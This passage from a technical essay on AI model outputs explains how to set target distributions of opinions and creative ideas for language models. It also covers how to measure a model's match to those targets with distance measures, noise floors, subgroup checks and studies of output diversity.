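T is the filtered target and P_H is the population's distribution. Suppose a teacher wants 100 short essays about car-free streets for a class debate, with positions in realistic proportions but no falsehoods. In this version of the survey, 5% of residents say there is nothing to expand because the city has no car-free streets, but it has several.

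| Answer | Survey | Filtered target |
|---|---|---|
| Expand broadly | 50% | 52.6% |
| Expand with exemptions | 30% | 31.6% |
| Keep current access | 15% | 15.8% |
| The city has no car-free streets | 5% | 0% |

Each remaining share is the old one divided by 0.95. The total variation distance between the two columns is half the sum of the changes:

(0.026 + 0.016 + 0.008 + 0.050) / 2 = 0.05

This distance always equals the share the developer removed. If 30% of residents had held the false belief, the distance would be 0.30, and calling the result public opinion would be inaccurate.

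Rescaling also assumes that the mistaken residents, once corrected, would divide the same way as everyone else. Giving all five points to "expand broadly" would produce the same distance of 0.05, so the developer can't tell from the distance whether the points were reassigned fairly. The developer could find out by telling those residents the truth and asking them again.

Sorensen and colleagues suggest building the window either by polling people and setting a minimum level of support, or by listing unreasonable answers and using a language model to detect responses that imply them. The list is better for excluding false or harmful views because each entry can include a reason.

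Requiring a minimum level of support can keep false answers and remove true ones. Kazeev and Phan cite a 2019 Gallup report that 40% of Americans believe in creationism, enough to pass any plausible minimum. A 10% minimum would remove the last answer in the table, but it would also remove that answer if it were true. For factual claims, only evidence should decide what stays in the window.

For some tasks, the target should keep people's errors. A city planning an information campaign, for example, wants its simulated residents to include people who don't know about the car-free streets. Wu and Bodhwani ask developers to state whether they are estimating a human distribution or deliberately changing it. Developers can do this by publishing the survey's shares next to the filtered ones.

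### Questions that mix fact and value

Now suppose the 5% instead say, "Keep current access, because the car-free streets have delayed ambulances." The records show no delays. In this version, 20% of residents want to keep current access, and a quarter of them give a false reason.

Deleting the whole answer lowers the share for "keep current access" to 15.8%, so a filter meant to remove factual errors has cut one side's support by about a fifth. Deleting only the false reason restores the 50/30/20 split. That split may overstate the opposition, since some of these residents would change their minds if they saw the records, though others would still oppose the plan for another reason.

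The direct solution is to ask them what they would want if the ambulance claim were false. Kazeev and Phan consider such questions a real improvement but not a complete fix, because people's existing beliefs influence their answers. If the developer can't ask, it can at least report that between 15% and 20% of residents would oppose expansion once they knew the facts, assuming that the correction changes nobody else's mind.

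These cases are probably common. Kazeev and Phan cite studies in which people treated politically convenient claims as more probable and confused moral claims with factual ones. If false reasons are more common on one side of a dispute, deleting every answer that contains one will shift the target toward the other side, even though each deletion looks justified. A developer can check for this by comparing each side's total support before and after filtering.

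### False balance

An Overton answer has a similar problem if it creates false balance by presenting vaccine safety and a vaccine myth as two respectable positions. Sorensen and colleagues would let the model report how certain each answer is as well as how much support it has, though they add that language models had difficulty reporting certainty in 2024. An answer's support can differ greatly from its certainty. Reporting that 40% of Americans believe in creationism makes it sound credible, so for a factual claim the response should give the strength of the evidence.

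A target distribution that includes a falsehood can do more damage than a falsely balanced essay, because some users would receive only the falsehood, stated as fact.

Users' doubts might also push a model toward false balance. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested this by adding increasingly skeptical remarks to the same questions about climate change, vaccines and evolution, using three small open models. None of the models retreated into false balance. On climate, Llama 3.1 8B used almost three times as much language asserting the scientific consensus with strong skeptics as with neutral users. On vaccines, however, its rebuttals of myths became slightly weaker. Over five turns of mounting pressure about climate, it also stated established facts less firmly, even as it corrected myths more firmly. Most of these measurements count words and phrases, and current assistants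 are far larger, so the rates won't apply to them. The results are still a good reason to test a filter with skeptical users and in long conversations.

### Deleting views that people can defend

A developer trying to exclude falsehood and harm can easily remove too many views from the target. Asked about "aborting a baby", an early version of Delphi answered "It's murder", and a later one answered "It's acceptable". In a 2021 Pew poll, 59% of Americans said abortion should be legal in all or most cases, and 39% said it should be illegal in all or most cases. Each version of Delphi left out a view that tens of millions of people hold. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* attributes such omissions to reducing annotators' judgments to a single label, and warns that the missing views may belong disproportionately to marginalized groups.

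Models can narrow the range of answers without any deliberate filter. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared models' and people's judgments about which patient should receive a transplant. Even where people persistently disagreed, the models tended to settle on one recommendation.

Such a loss adds little to the usual measure of error. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, a group splits 70/20/10 over three plausible answers and a model predicts 70/30/0. The distance is only 0.10, but the model never gives the answer that one person in ten would give. The distance measures only how much probability moved, so it is the same whether the deleted answer was a falsehood or a minority view.

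For each answer it deletes, the developer therefore needs to record either the false claim and the evidence against it or the harm and who would suffer it. Low support for an answer is not a reason to delete it. In doubtful cases the developer should keep the answer, because outsiders can notice a falsehood in a model's responses and complain about it, but they can't notice a view that is missing. If the developer leaves a harmful view out of the target, the model can still explain who holds it and why, without arguing for it.

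### What the probabilities stand for

All the targets so far are based on how many people hold each view. For scientific questions, this often gives roughly the right result by luck. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) notes that models mostly repeat mainstream science because it dominates online writing about technical subjects. A developer could instead take the probabilities from the evidence, or from *moral credences*, degrees of confidence in different ethical theories. Being 70% confident in a view would justify different behavior than knowing that 70% of people hold it.

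| Source | What 70% means | What it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 70 people in 100 give this answer | Giving it in 70% of simulated responses |
| Evidence | The claim is 70% likely to be true | Telling every user that it is about 70% likely |
| Moral credence | Confidence of 70% in an ethical theory | Giving that theory a weight of 0.7 in a single decision |

Evidence that leaves a claim uncertain doesn't justify answering at random. Suppose a claim has a 70% chance of being true. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, is the squared gap between the probability a model states and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false), so lower is better. Stating 70% every time gives an expected score of 0.21, and always asserting the claim gives 0.30. Asserting it at random in 70% of responses and denying it in the rest gives the worst score, 0.42.

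In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) use moral credences to represent population shares, so if people are evenly split between two ethical theories, each theory gets a credence of 0.5. They note that a credence can also express one person's confidence. That confidence can differ widely from the population share, since someone who knows the public is evenly split may still have good arguments for being 80% sure of one theory.

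A credence of 0.7 in a theory does not mean following it 70% of the time on either reading. A common rule, maximum expected choiceworthiness, multiplies each theory's score for an action by the credence in that theory, then picks the action with the highest total. Suppose a theory with credence 0.7 scores refusing an exemption for disabled residents' cars at 1 and granting it at 0, while a theory with credence 0.3 scores granting it at 10 and refusing it at 0. Granting gets 0.3 × 10 = 3 and refusing gets 0.7, so under this rule the exemption is granted every time. The example also shows a weakness of the rule, which is that a theory with little support can determine the choice if its scores are extreme.

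Szabo and Modgil argue that credences should change with the situation too. They imagine a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. It can save either an unconscious patient or a stock of insulin that might later save many people. The case for saving the insulin depends on a forecast about the blockade, and the robot lacks the time and computing power to make that forecast well. They would therefore have the robot give less weight to the theory that judges actions by their consequences, even if most people favor that theory, and rescue the patient. They accept the odd result that when credences vary from one action to another, an action can lose even though it ranks above the winner under every theory.

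The teacher's essays can draw on two of these sources at once, taking their positions from the population and their facts from the evidence. About half the essays therefore argue for broad expansion, and every essay that mentions ambulances, whichever side it takes, reports that the records show no delays.

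## Measuring how closely a model matches its target

The teacher can sort the 100 essays by position and count them. Even if the model's probabilities match the target perfectly, the counts will rarely equal it exactly. They also won't show whether the split would stay the same if the request were reworded. So testing a claimed match takes several decisions besides counting. These decisions are easiest to describe for questions with fixed answer options, because free text also requires a way to judge which answers are similar.

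### Choosing what to measure

Token probabilities are the quickest to collect. The tester asks the question once, reads the probability that each option letter will be the next token, and rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. The result has no sampling noise. But rescaling hides any probability the model gives to other replies, such as a refusal, and the method fails for models that reason before they answer. Companies may also withhold token probabilities. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 rejects requests for them and that Anthropic's programming interface doesn't provide them.

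Repeated sampling works with any model. The tester asks the question in many separate conversations, under the settings that the finished product will use, and counts the answers. Some replies won't contain a valid option. Suppose a model refuses 20% of the time and otherwise matches a 50/30/20 target exactly. Its total variation (TV) distance from the target is 0 if the tester leaves out refusals and 0.20 if the tester counts them as a fourth answer. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, leave invalid replies out of the distance and report their rate separately, so a reader has to look at both numbers.

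Asking for many answers in one reply takes fewer requests, but each answer can then depend on the ones before it, so the list doesn't show what the model would tell separate people. Meister and colleagues asked for 30 answers at a time, which is also too few for a precise estimate. They calculated that even 30 draws from the true human distribution would have an average total variation (TV) error of 0.115. This noise is probably part of why GPT-4 did worse when it simulated answers than when it stated percentages.

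A model can state a distribution in one request, but stated distributions also vary from run to run. Rennard and Xypolopoulos asked models to divide 1,000 imaginary respondents among the answer options. The models favored round numbers, and when GPT-4o-mini took the same survey four times, its distributions for the same question differed between runs by an average total variation distance (TV) of about 0.12. A tester should therefore average several stated distributions.

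The tester should measure the distribution that the product will use. If people will read the model's own answers, the tester should sample those answers. Meister and colleagues suggest another design, in which the model states the percentages and a random-number generator uses them to pick the answer. For that design, the tester should measure the stated distribution.

A good result for one doesn't guarantee a good result for the other, since Liu and colleagues found that the two disagreed on the most likely answer 37% of the time. Arabi and colleagues told a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, and it gave heads a probability of 67.8%. Yet the model correctly named most of the distributions described in the prompts. Training can narrow this gap, but a tester can't assume that it has.

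### Four distances and when they mislead

Let P be the target distribution and Q the model's distribution. Four measures of the distance between them are common:

- Total variation: TV = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|
- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · ln(P(y) / Q(y))
- Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence: JS = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M is the average of P and Q
- Wasserstein distance: W = Σ |F_P(k) − F_Q(k)|, where F(k) is the total share of all options up to and including option k

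The table applies these measures to three models with the same target, 0.7/0.2/0.1 over three ordered options such as "agree", "unsure" and "disagree". The last column divides the Wasserstein distance by its maximum, which is the number of options minus one.

| Model's answers | TV | KL(P‖Q) | KL(Q‖P) | JS | Wasserstein, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 / 0.3 / 0 | 0.10 | infinite | 0.122 | 0.040 | 0.05 |
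| 0.6 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.027 | 0.029 | 0.007 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 / 0.2 / 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.039 | 0.046 | 0.010 | 0.10 |

*TV* is the easiest to interpret. A distance of 0.10 means that 10 answers in 100 would have to change for the model to match the target. But all three models get the same score, including the first, which never gives the third answer. A tester who uses TV should also list every answer that the model gives much less often than people do. The tester needs enough draws to distinguish a missing answer from an unlucky sample. If an answer's target share is p, about 3/p draws reduce the chance of missing it by luck to 5%, so an answer with a 1% share needs about 300 draws.

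*KL divergence* singles out the first model, because dividing by a probability of zero makes KL(P‖Q) infinite. This is a drawback when answers are sampled. In 100 draws, a perfect model has a 37% chance of never producing an answer with a 1% share, which would make its measured divergence infinite. The result also depends on the direction in which KL is computed. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) points out that swapping the model and the humans in the formula could reverse a conclusion about whether the model represents people well.

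*JS divergence* is the same in both directions and never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. Its values look small, which is the main danger in using it. The first model's score is 0.040 with natural logarithms and 0.057 with base-2 logarithms. Some researchers report the square root, which is 0.20 for the natural-logarithm score. Wu and Bodhwani therefore ask researchers to state which version they use.

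How well a model appears to match its target can depend on the measure. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), models' answers to a security survey seemed close to those of human experts on a JS-based score, but for most models, agreement fell sharply on a chi-square-based score, which gives more weight to errors on rare answers. Model rankings may be more stable than absolute scores. TV and JS correlated at 0.92 across a subset of the models in *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well models simulate human behavior.

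*Wasserstein distance* accounts for the order of the options by measuring both how much probability has to move and how many steps it has to go. In the third model, a tenth of the probability has moved two steps, from "agree" to "disagree", so its distance is twice that of the second model. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this measure because confusing "strongly agree" with "agree" is a smaller error than confusing it with "strongly disagree". TV is the better choice for options with no natural order, such as political parties, because the Wasserstein distance would depend on the order in which they were listed.

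Wasserstein distance can also make an overconfident model look good. Suppose people split 25/50/25 over three ordered options and a model always picks the middle one. The TV distance is 0.50, but the rescaled Wasserstein distance is only 0.25, because every misplaced answer is one step away. To address this, *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) also reports, separately, how far the model's average and spread are from people's. In this example, the model's average would be exactly right, but its spread would be zero.

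### What a blind guess would score

Liu and colleagues used an alignment score equal to 1 minus the rescaled Wasserstein distance, averaged over questions, so a perfect match scores 1. When their three models represented respondents from 66 countries and regions, the stated distributions scored between 0.843 and 0.875, and the token probabilities between 0.765 and 0.804. The stated distributions scored higher because of their shape, as the two methods' most likely answers were about equally close to people's most common answer.

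These scores look high partly because even an uninformed guess can score well on this scale. If residents split 50/30/20 among three options, a model that uses no information about them and gives each option one third of the probability has an alignment score of 0.85.

Liu and colleagues asked OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct for stated distributions without naming a country and compared them with all 66 sets of survey results. Mongolia was the second-closest match, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text in training. They matched because Mongolians' answers happen to be spread almost evenly over the options, and the model's stated distributions were also very flat. The table compares the model with a uniform guess. The last column gives the model's improvement over that guess as a share of the greatest improvement possible.

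| | Model's score | Uniform guess | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.892 | 0.800 | 46% |
| Mongolia | 0.888 | 0.863 | 18% |
| Myanmar | 0.767 | 0.750 | 7% |

The last column shows that the model did much better than guessing for Americans and only slightly better for Mongolians, even though the first column suggests that it represents both groups equally well.

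Liu and colleagues propose a different correction that mixes the stated distribution with the token probabilities until the most likely answer is usually the one the model would give. Across six models and three sets of surveys, these two answers matched on 95.6% of questions, up from 71.6%, but the TV distance from human answers rose from 0.288 to 0.338. OLMo's ranking for Mongolia fell from second to tenth. The mixture is useful for estimating opinion, but it can't show that a model meets a target because users never receive answers drawn from it.

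### What a perfect model would score

A perfect model doesn't score 0 either, because of chance. If it simulates a fair coin 100 times, the share of heads has a standard deviation of 0.05. On average, a normally distributed quantity lies about 0.8 standard deviations from its mean, so the average TV distance is about 0.04. For any number of options, Rennard and Xypolopoulos give the approximation

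expected TV ≈ ½ · √(2 / (πn)) · Σ √(p_i(1 − p_i))

where n is the number of draws and p_i is the target share of option i. This expected distance is the *noise floor*. For a 50/30/20 target, it is 0.054 with 100 draws and 0.017 with 1,000. Cutting it in half takes four times as many draws. As *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) notes, more draws shrink only the noise, and any mismatch in the model's own probabilities remains.

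The floor rises with the number of options, so raw distances for different questions aren't comparable. Arabi and colleagues therefore report *excess TV*, the measured distance minus the average distance of a perfect sampler with the same number of draws. A model with a measured distance of 0.09 on the fair coin after 100 flips has an excess TV of about 0.05.

Subtracting the floor is only an approximate correction, and it is most accurate for models close to their target. If a model gives heads 70% of the time, its true distance from a fair coin is 0.20. The distance measured from 100 flips will also be 0.20 on average, because chance raises the measured share of heads about as often as it lowers it. Subtracting the floor of 0.04 gives 0.16, which understates the error.

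The average floor also isn't enough to interpret a single test. A perfect fair-coin sampler lands more than 0.10 from the target in about 3.5% of 100-flip tests, so a distance above 0.10 is good evidence of a mismatch. A smaller distance is weak evidence of a match, because a model that gives heads 55% of the time would stay within 0.10 in more than 85% of such tests. To show that a model is within some tolerance, a developer has to choose the tolerance first and then collect enough draws to rule out larger errors.

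When the target is also a sample, a tester can use the method in *UnpredictaBench* (2026), a test of randomness in language models. The tester pools the model's answers with the reference answers, splits the pool at random 999 times, and checks whether the distance between the two original sets is larger than these random splits would produce.

### Errors in the survey itself

Survey results come from a sample of people, and collecting more answers from the model doesn't make those results more accurate. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* warns that a target from 15 respondents is less stable than one from 350. For a true split of 50/30/20, the formula above gives a floor of about 0.14 with 15 respondents and 0.03 with 350. If both the survey and the model's answers are samples, the tester replaces 1/n in the formula with 1/n + 1/m, where m is the number of respondents.

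The number of people interviewed overstates the precision of most surveys. Pollsters give extra weight to people from groups that are less likely to respond, and unequal weights make the results noisier. The usual correction is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

where w is each respondent's weight. In the Pew surveys that Rennard and Xypolopoulos used, this correction cut the sample size roughly in half.

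Ignoring this noise can create false findings. After correcting for it, Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that models did no worse on unusual combinations of traits than on common ones. Before the correction, GPT-4o-mini seemed to have trouble with unusual combinations because its simulation of Republican atheists, who are rare, had a raw error of 0.277. About 0.099 of that error was noise from the small number of real Republican atheists in the survey.

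Other survey errors don't shrink with sample size. Opinions may have changed since the interviews, and a translated question may mean something slightly different. Published results may also be in a model's training data, which would make its answers look more accurate on those questions than on new ones. A developer can reduce the problems of outdated opinions and training data overlap by including some recent questions with unpublished results.

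### Option order and wording

Suppose a model answers "expand broadly" 60% of the time when that option comes first and 40% of the time when it comes last. The average matches a 50% target, but the model misses the target by ten points in each order. Testers should therefore report the result for each order as well as the average. The order of options also affects people's answers, so at least one version should use the order from the original survey. Rennard and Xypolopoulos used only that order, so their results don't show how much the order mattered.

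The same applies to wording. A tester can write several paraphrases of a question and compare the answers, but some of the differences will be chance. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) notes that with 100 draws per version, chance alone produces a standard deviation of up to 0.05. Suppose the share of "yes" answers is near one half and varies between paraphrases with a standard deviation of 0.07. Variances add, so the part due to wording is

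√(0.07² − 0.05²) ≈ 0.049

Without the correction, the tester would overstate the effect of wording by more than 40%. A model that always says "yes" to one paraphrase and "no" to another could still average a 50/50 split, so a target meant to hold for each user has to hold for each wording.

### Comparing the model with people

Meister and colleagues asked crowd workers to estimate how various American groups had answered questions about politics and books. Their average total variation error was 0.250. GPT-4's was 0.204 when it stated a distribution and 0.237 when it wrote out simulated answers. Beating people at this task is a low bar, though, because people are poor judges of what members of the opposing party think, and their guesses would not be an acceptable substitute for survey results.

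A better baseline is the distance between two samples from the same group. Rennard and Xypolopoulos split the real respondents from each group into two random halves. For groups defined by one trait, such as age or religion, the halves differed by an average total variation distance (TV) of 0.079, while GPT-4o-mini's simulations differed from the real answers by 0.212.

In their data, real groups differed from the whole US population by only about 0.04 to 0.09 on average, depending on the trait. Using the national result for every group would therefore have come much closer to the real answers than GPT-4o-mini did. A developer who has national figures but no group figures should apply this tougher test and check that the model improves on the national figures.

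Human disagreement can also make a poor score look better. In *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025), a set of models had a TV distance of 0.49 from human labelers on detailed categories. When the researchers divided the human labelers into two sets, those sets were 0.45 apart. On broader categories, the models were 0.32 from the humans, while the two sets of humans were only 0.19 apart. The models came close to the human level of agreement only on the detailed categories, where the humans disagreed much more with one another.

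### Errors that cancel between groups

A model can match the overall distribution and still make large errors within groups. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of people in one group choose option A, and 20% do in a second group of the same size. A model that reverses these percentages still gets the overall figure of 50% right, but it is off by 60 percentage points in each group.

| | People choosing A | Model choosing A | TV |
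|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 80% | 20% | 0.60 |
| Second group | 20% | 80% | 0.60 |
| Both together | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The model meets the target if the target covers only the whole population and nobody will ask for answers by group, but an analyst who compares the groups will get the opposite of the right result. An average weighted by group size, an average that counts every group equally and the score for the worst group can all differ, so evaluators should report which one they used and how many respondents each group had.

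Testing one trait at a time isn't enough. Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested eight models on 15 Pew surveys from 2017 to 2021, describing respondents by up to three traits. For pairs of traits, such as race and party, they checked whether the model's error was closer to the sum of its errors for each trait alone or to its error for just one of them. The error for one trait was the closer match in 75% to 82% of cases. For GPT-4o-mini it was closer in 78% of cases, compared with about 40% expected if the model had combined both traits perfectly and 84% if it had used only one.

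The models were especially likely to ignore race and religion, the two traits that made the most difference to real people's opinions. GPT-5.5's error was more than a third lower than GPT-4o-mini's on the two surveys both answered, but it ignored one of the two traits about as often. A model could therefore do well on Black respondents and on Republicans separately and still misrepresent Black Republicans. The study covers only English multiple-choice questions, and describing respondents with a life story or an interview might work better than listing their traits.

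### Answers that don't go together

Statisticians call the split on a single question its *marginal distribution*. A model can match every marginal and still combine the answers in ways that people don't. Suppose half of a city's residents want more car-free streets, the other half want cheaper parking, and nobody wants both. If a model answers each question with an independent 50/50 draw, it matches both marginals. But a quarter of its simulated residents want both and another quarter want neither, although no such people exist. The TV distance over the four possible combinations is 0.50.

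In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in answers to 193 questions from the World Values Survey. They compared two ways of making a small model, Phi-3 Mini, represent ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives. They either told the model which group to represent or used OpinionGPT, an existing set of versions of the model, each trained on Reddit posts by members of one group. Each version answered every question 500 times.

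OpinionGPT's marginals were more accurate than the prompted model's for eight of the ten groups. To test how answers to different questions were related, Williams and colleagues averaged each group's answers to each question and measured how strongly every pair of questions correlated across the groups. They then compared these correlations with those in the real survey, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The prompted model scored 0.158 and OpinionGPT 0.090. Two random halves of the real respondents scored 0.999, so noise in the survey can't explain the low scores.

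Both methods reproduced the correlations badly. The one with better marginals did slightly worse on their pattern but came somewhat closer on their size. This evidence comes from one small model, and each correlation rests on only ten group averages, so it doesn't show how well larger models do or whether each simulated person's answers fit together. To check whether the answers fit together, a tester would have the model complete a whole questionnaire as one respondent, with each answer depending on the earlier ones, and repeat this for many respondents.

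This test is unnecessary for a target that covers a single question, but essential for a simulated survey if the analyst wants to know, for example, whether supporters of car-free streets also support higher parking fees.

### A checklist for a claimed match

Wu and Bodhwani ask anyone who claims a match to name the reference population, explain how they collected the model's answers and say which measure supports the claim. With that information, a reader can ask:

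1. Did the tester measure what users will receive? Stated percentages are no evidence about sampled answers.
2. What were the sampling settings, how many answers did the tester collect, and how many were invalid?
3. Does the distance suit the options? Wasserstein needs a natural order, and a low TV can hide a missing answer.
4. How much better is the score than a uniform guess and, for a group, than the national result?
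5. How far is the score above the noise floor, counting both the model's draws and the survey's effective sample size?
6. Does the match hold for each order of the options and each reasonable wording?
7. What is the score for the worst group, and how many real respondents does it rest on?
8. If anyone will analyze several answers together, do they go together as people's answers do?
9. Could the model have seen the survey results in training?

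## Setting and testing a target for creative work

The target for the teacher's essays comes from a survey of the city's residents. No survey covers a request such as "write a metaphor about time", and the possible answers are unlimited, so a developer has to decide what a good spread of answers would be before testing whether a model produces it.

Participants in *Beyond One Output* (2026), a study of how people inspect model outputs, wanted different things from the spread of those outputs, and these wishes lead to different targets. Two who worked on creative writing wanted to offer their users a range of story directions, while another wanted the spread to match "the output of actual people".

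### Three possible targets

One option is to match *human frequencies* by collecting many people's answers to the same prompt and having the model give each idea as often as they do. *The Geometry of Creative Variability* (2025) uses human variation as its standard in this way, so a model should vary widely where people do and converge where people agree. But people's most common ideas are often clichés, and a model that matched these frequencies would repeat them.

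Giving *equal weight* to all good answers removes the clichés' advantage, but someone has to list the answers. If the list has separate entries for "river", "stream" and "current", flowing water gets three shares of the weight. Equal weights for groups of people have the same weakness. A barely acceptable idea also gets as much weight as the best one.

*Broad coverage* requires many different good ideas to appear and leaves their frequencies open.

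| Target | One user, one draft | One user, a batch of drafts | Many users, one draft each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human frequencies | Often a cliché | Repeats common ideas | As varied as human writing |
| Equal weight | Any good idea, not the best one | Few repeats if the list is long | Very varied, but needs a complete list |
| Broad coverage | No effect | Good fit | Too weak, since one idea can still dominate |

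For a single draft, quality matters more than matching any target distribution. Coverage is a suitable target for a batch of drafts, but it has to apply to the batch as a whole. Even if a model gave equal weight to 100 good ideas, ten independent drafts would repeat at least one idea 37% of the time. To avoid repeats, the model needs to see its earlier drafts or write all ten together.

Coverage is too weak a target for a whole population of users. A model could produce a hundred different ideas across a million users and still give 90% of them the same one. Copying human frequencies would prevent this, but it would also require the model to produce clichés. Under a better rule, the model's most common idea would be no more frequent in its answers than the most common human idea is in human writing. The developer can then set the other frequencies according to quality.

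### How to measure variety

The cheapest measure is *embedding similarity*. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, or vector, and gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The similarity of two texts with vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A cosine similarity of 1 means the vectors for two responses point the same way, and a value near 0 means they have almost nothing in common. Testers usually average the similarity over all pairs of responses. The result also depends on topic, format and style, so two different ideas in similar wording can score high.

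Counting *distinct ideas* avoids this, but a person or a model has to decide which responses share an idea. Jain and colleagues' task categories help because they specify what counts as a difference for each kind of request. Larger batches tend to contain more ideas, so counts are comparable only between batches of the same size.

A plain count gives an idea that appears once as much credit as one that appears fifty times. The *effective number* of ideas corrects for this by using entropy, a measure of how evenly the shares p_i are spread:

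effective number = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

The effective number of ideas equals the actual number when all ideas are equally common. For three ideas, it is 2.8 with a 50/30/20 split and 1.5 with a 90/5/5 split.

None of these measures detects nonsense, which is very varied. A *quality-weighted count* gives each distinct idea a score from 0 to 1 and adds up the scores. The last column below uses the simplest version, which scores a usable idea 1 and an unusable one 0.

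| Ten metaphors for time | Distinct ideas | Effective number | Quality-weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten rewordings of "river" | 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Seven rivers, a thief, a weaver and a candle | 4 | 2.6 | 4 |
| Three rivers, three thieves, two weavers and two candles | 4 | 3.9 | 4 |
| Ten different comparisons, four of them meaningless | 10 | 10.0 | 6 |

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended requests and compared them with scores from language models and reward models. The scores agreed less with the average human rating when people disagreed about a response, or when the responses were of similar quality. Part of the drop for responses of similar quality is statistical, because correlations shrink when scores cover a narrow range. Still, a developer who filters creative work with an automatic judge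 should check that it isn't discarding unusual answers that many readers like.

### The dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind"

Jiang and colleagues made the best-known case that models give too little variety. They extracted 26,070 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and chose 100 for close study. They tested more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25, sampling 50 responses per request from each model at temperature 1.

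In 79% of model-request pairs, the model's responses had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen model wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings showed one large cluster around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

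Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated parts of this work with 15 mostly newer models and 12 topics. A language model labeled what each of 750 metaphors compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, and a weaver appeared in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. In responses from 43 of the original models, rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. The metaphors had one dominant idea and many rare ones rather than two clusters. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics.

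The rare ideas came largely from responses that offered several metaphors at once. The effective number was 6.2 when every comparison was counted, but only 1.9 among the 617 responses that gave just one metaphor, 85.1% of which used a river. Someone who asks for one metaphor and gets one will see even less variety than 6.2 would imply.

A more serious criticism is that two responses can pass the 0.8 threshold even when their ideas differ. As a reference point, Jiang and colleagues used responses to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of only about 0.11. But any two sensible answers to one prompt share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs of responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them were above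 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas. In the original work, 61.2% of all same-prompt pairs passed 0.8, even under a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is about two to three times the share for pairs with different ideas, so some repetition remains even after accounting for the similarity expected between answers to the same prompt.

Jiang and colleagues also had no human answers to the same requests to compare, and people might overuse "time is a river" too, since it is an ancient metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for three prompts but didn't use them because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

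The two groups also disagree about the remedy. Schaeffer and colleagues quote *Artificial Hivemind* as concluding that solutions "are needed at the model training level". Another version of the paper is milder, describing training as one part of a broader approach and the 0.11 figure as only a reference for the scale. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that rewording the prompt can help. They tried five rewordings, the strongest of which told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. An embedding-based measure of how many directions the responses spread in rose from 44 to 120. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the responses that the labeler could classify fell from 48% to about 35%.

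The gain in ideas was less certain. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and the share of responses the labeler couldn't classify about doubled. Nobody checked whether the new metaphors were good.

The reanalysis still supports the finding that models repeat themselves. The newer models had an average similarity of 0.805, so the problem persists in them, and the river's dominance doesn't depend on embeddings. But the two-cluster description no longer holds, and not every pair above 0.8 repeats an idea. Testing whether models repeat themselves more than people do required a different experiment.

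### Comparisons with people

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model answers to 390 prompts in 13 languages. Volunteers had already written about three answers to each prompt, and 23 open-weight models each wrote 50. The average similarity was 0.857 between two answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models, and 0.657 between answers from different people.

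The fairest comparison is between answers from two different models and answers from two different people. The models' answers were more similar by 0.093, and the shared topic can't explain this gap because both pairs answered the same prompt. Models' answers were more alike than people's in every language except Basque, where some small models wrote gibberish. A style common to the models could still account for part of the gap. Models wrote about four times as much as people, and Davey and colleagues adjusted for length only when comparing answers from the same model.

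Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) compared the plots of human and model stories in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* They took 44 prompts and popular short stories from a Reddit writing forum, and had ten models write stories from the same prompts. Annotators read a reference story and decided which of two others had the closer narrative. In the 11 cases where they compared a human reference with one human story and one model story, they chose the model's story as the closer one 73% of the time.

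Eleven cases is a very small sample, but an automated method that agreed with the annotators 82% of the time gave similar results on a much larger set. When one candidate came from the same source as the reference, the method picked it 31% of the time for human stories and 80% to 90% of the time for stories from most of the larger models. Prompting helped little. The models still produced similar narratives when the prompt included every earlier model story and an instruction to differ as much as possible. Rewording a prompt may therefore change imagery more easily than plot.

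These studies compare how spread out the answers are. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* tests coverage directly, with a design that a developer could reuse:

1. Split a large set of human responses into two equal halves, and treat one as the reference.
2. Measure how many reference responses have a close match in the other human half.
3. Replace the second half with the same number of model responses and measure again.

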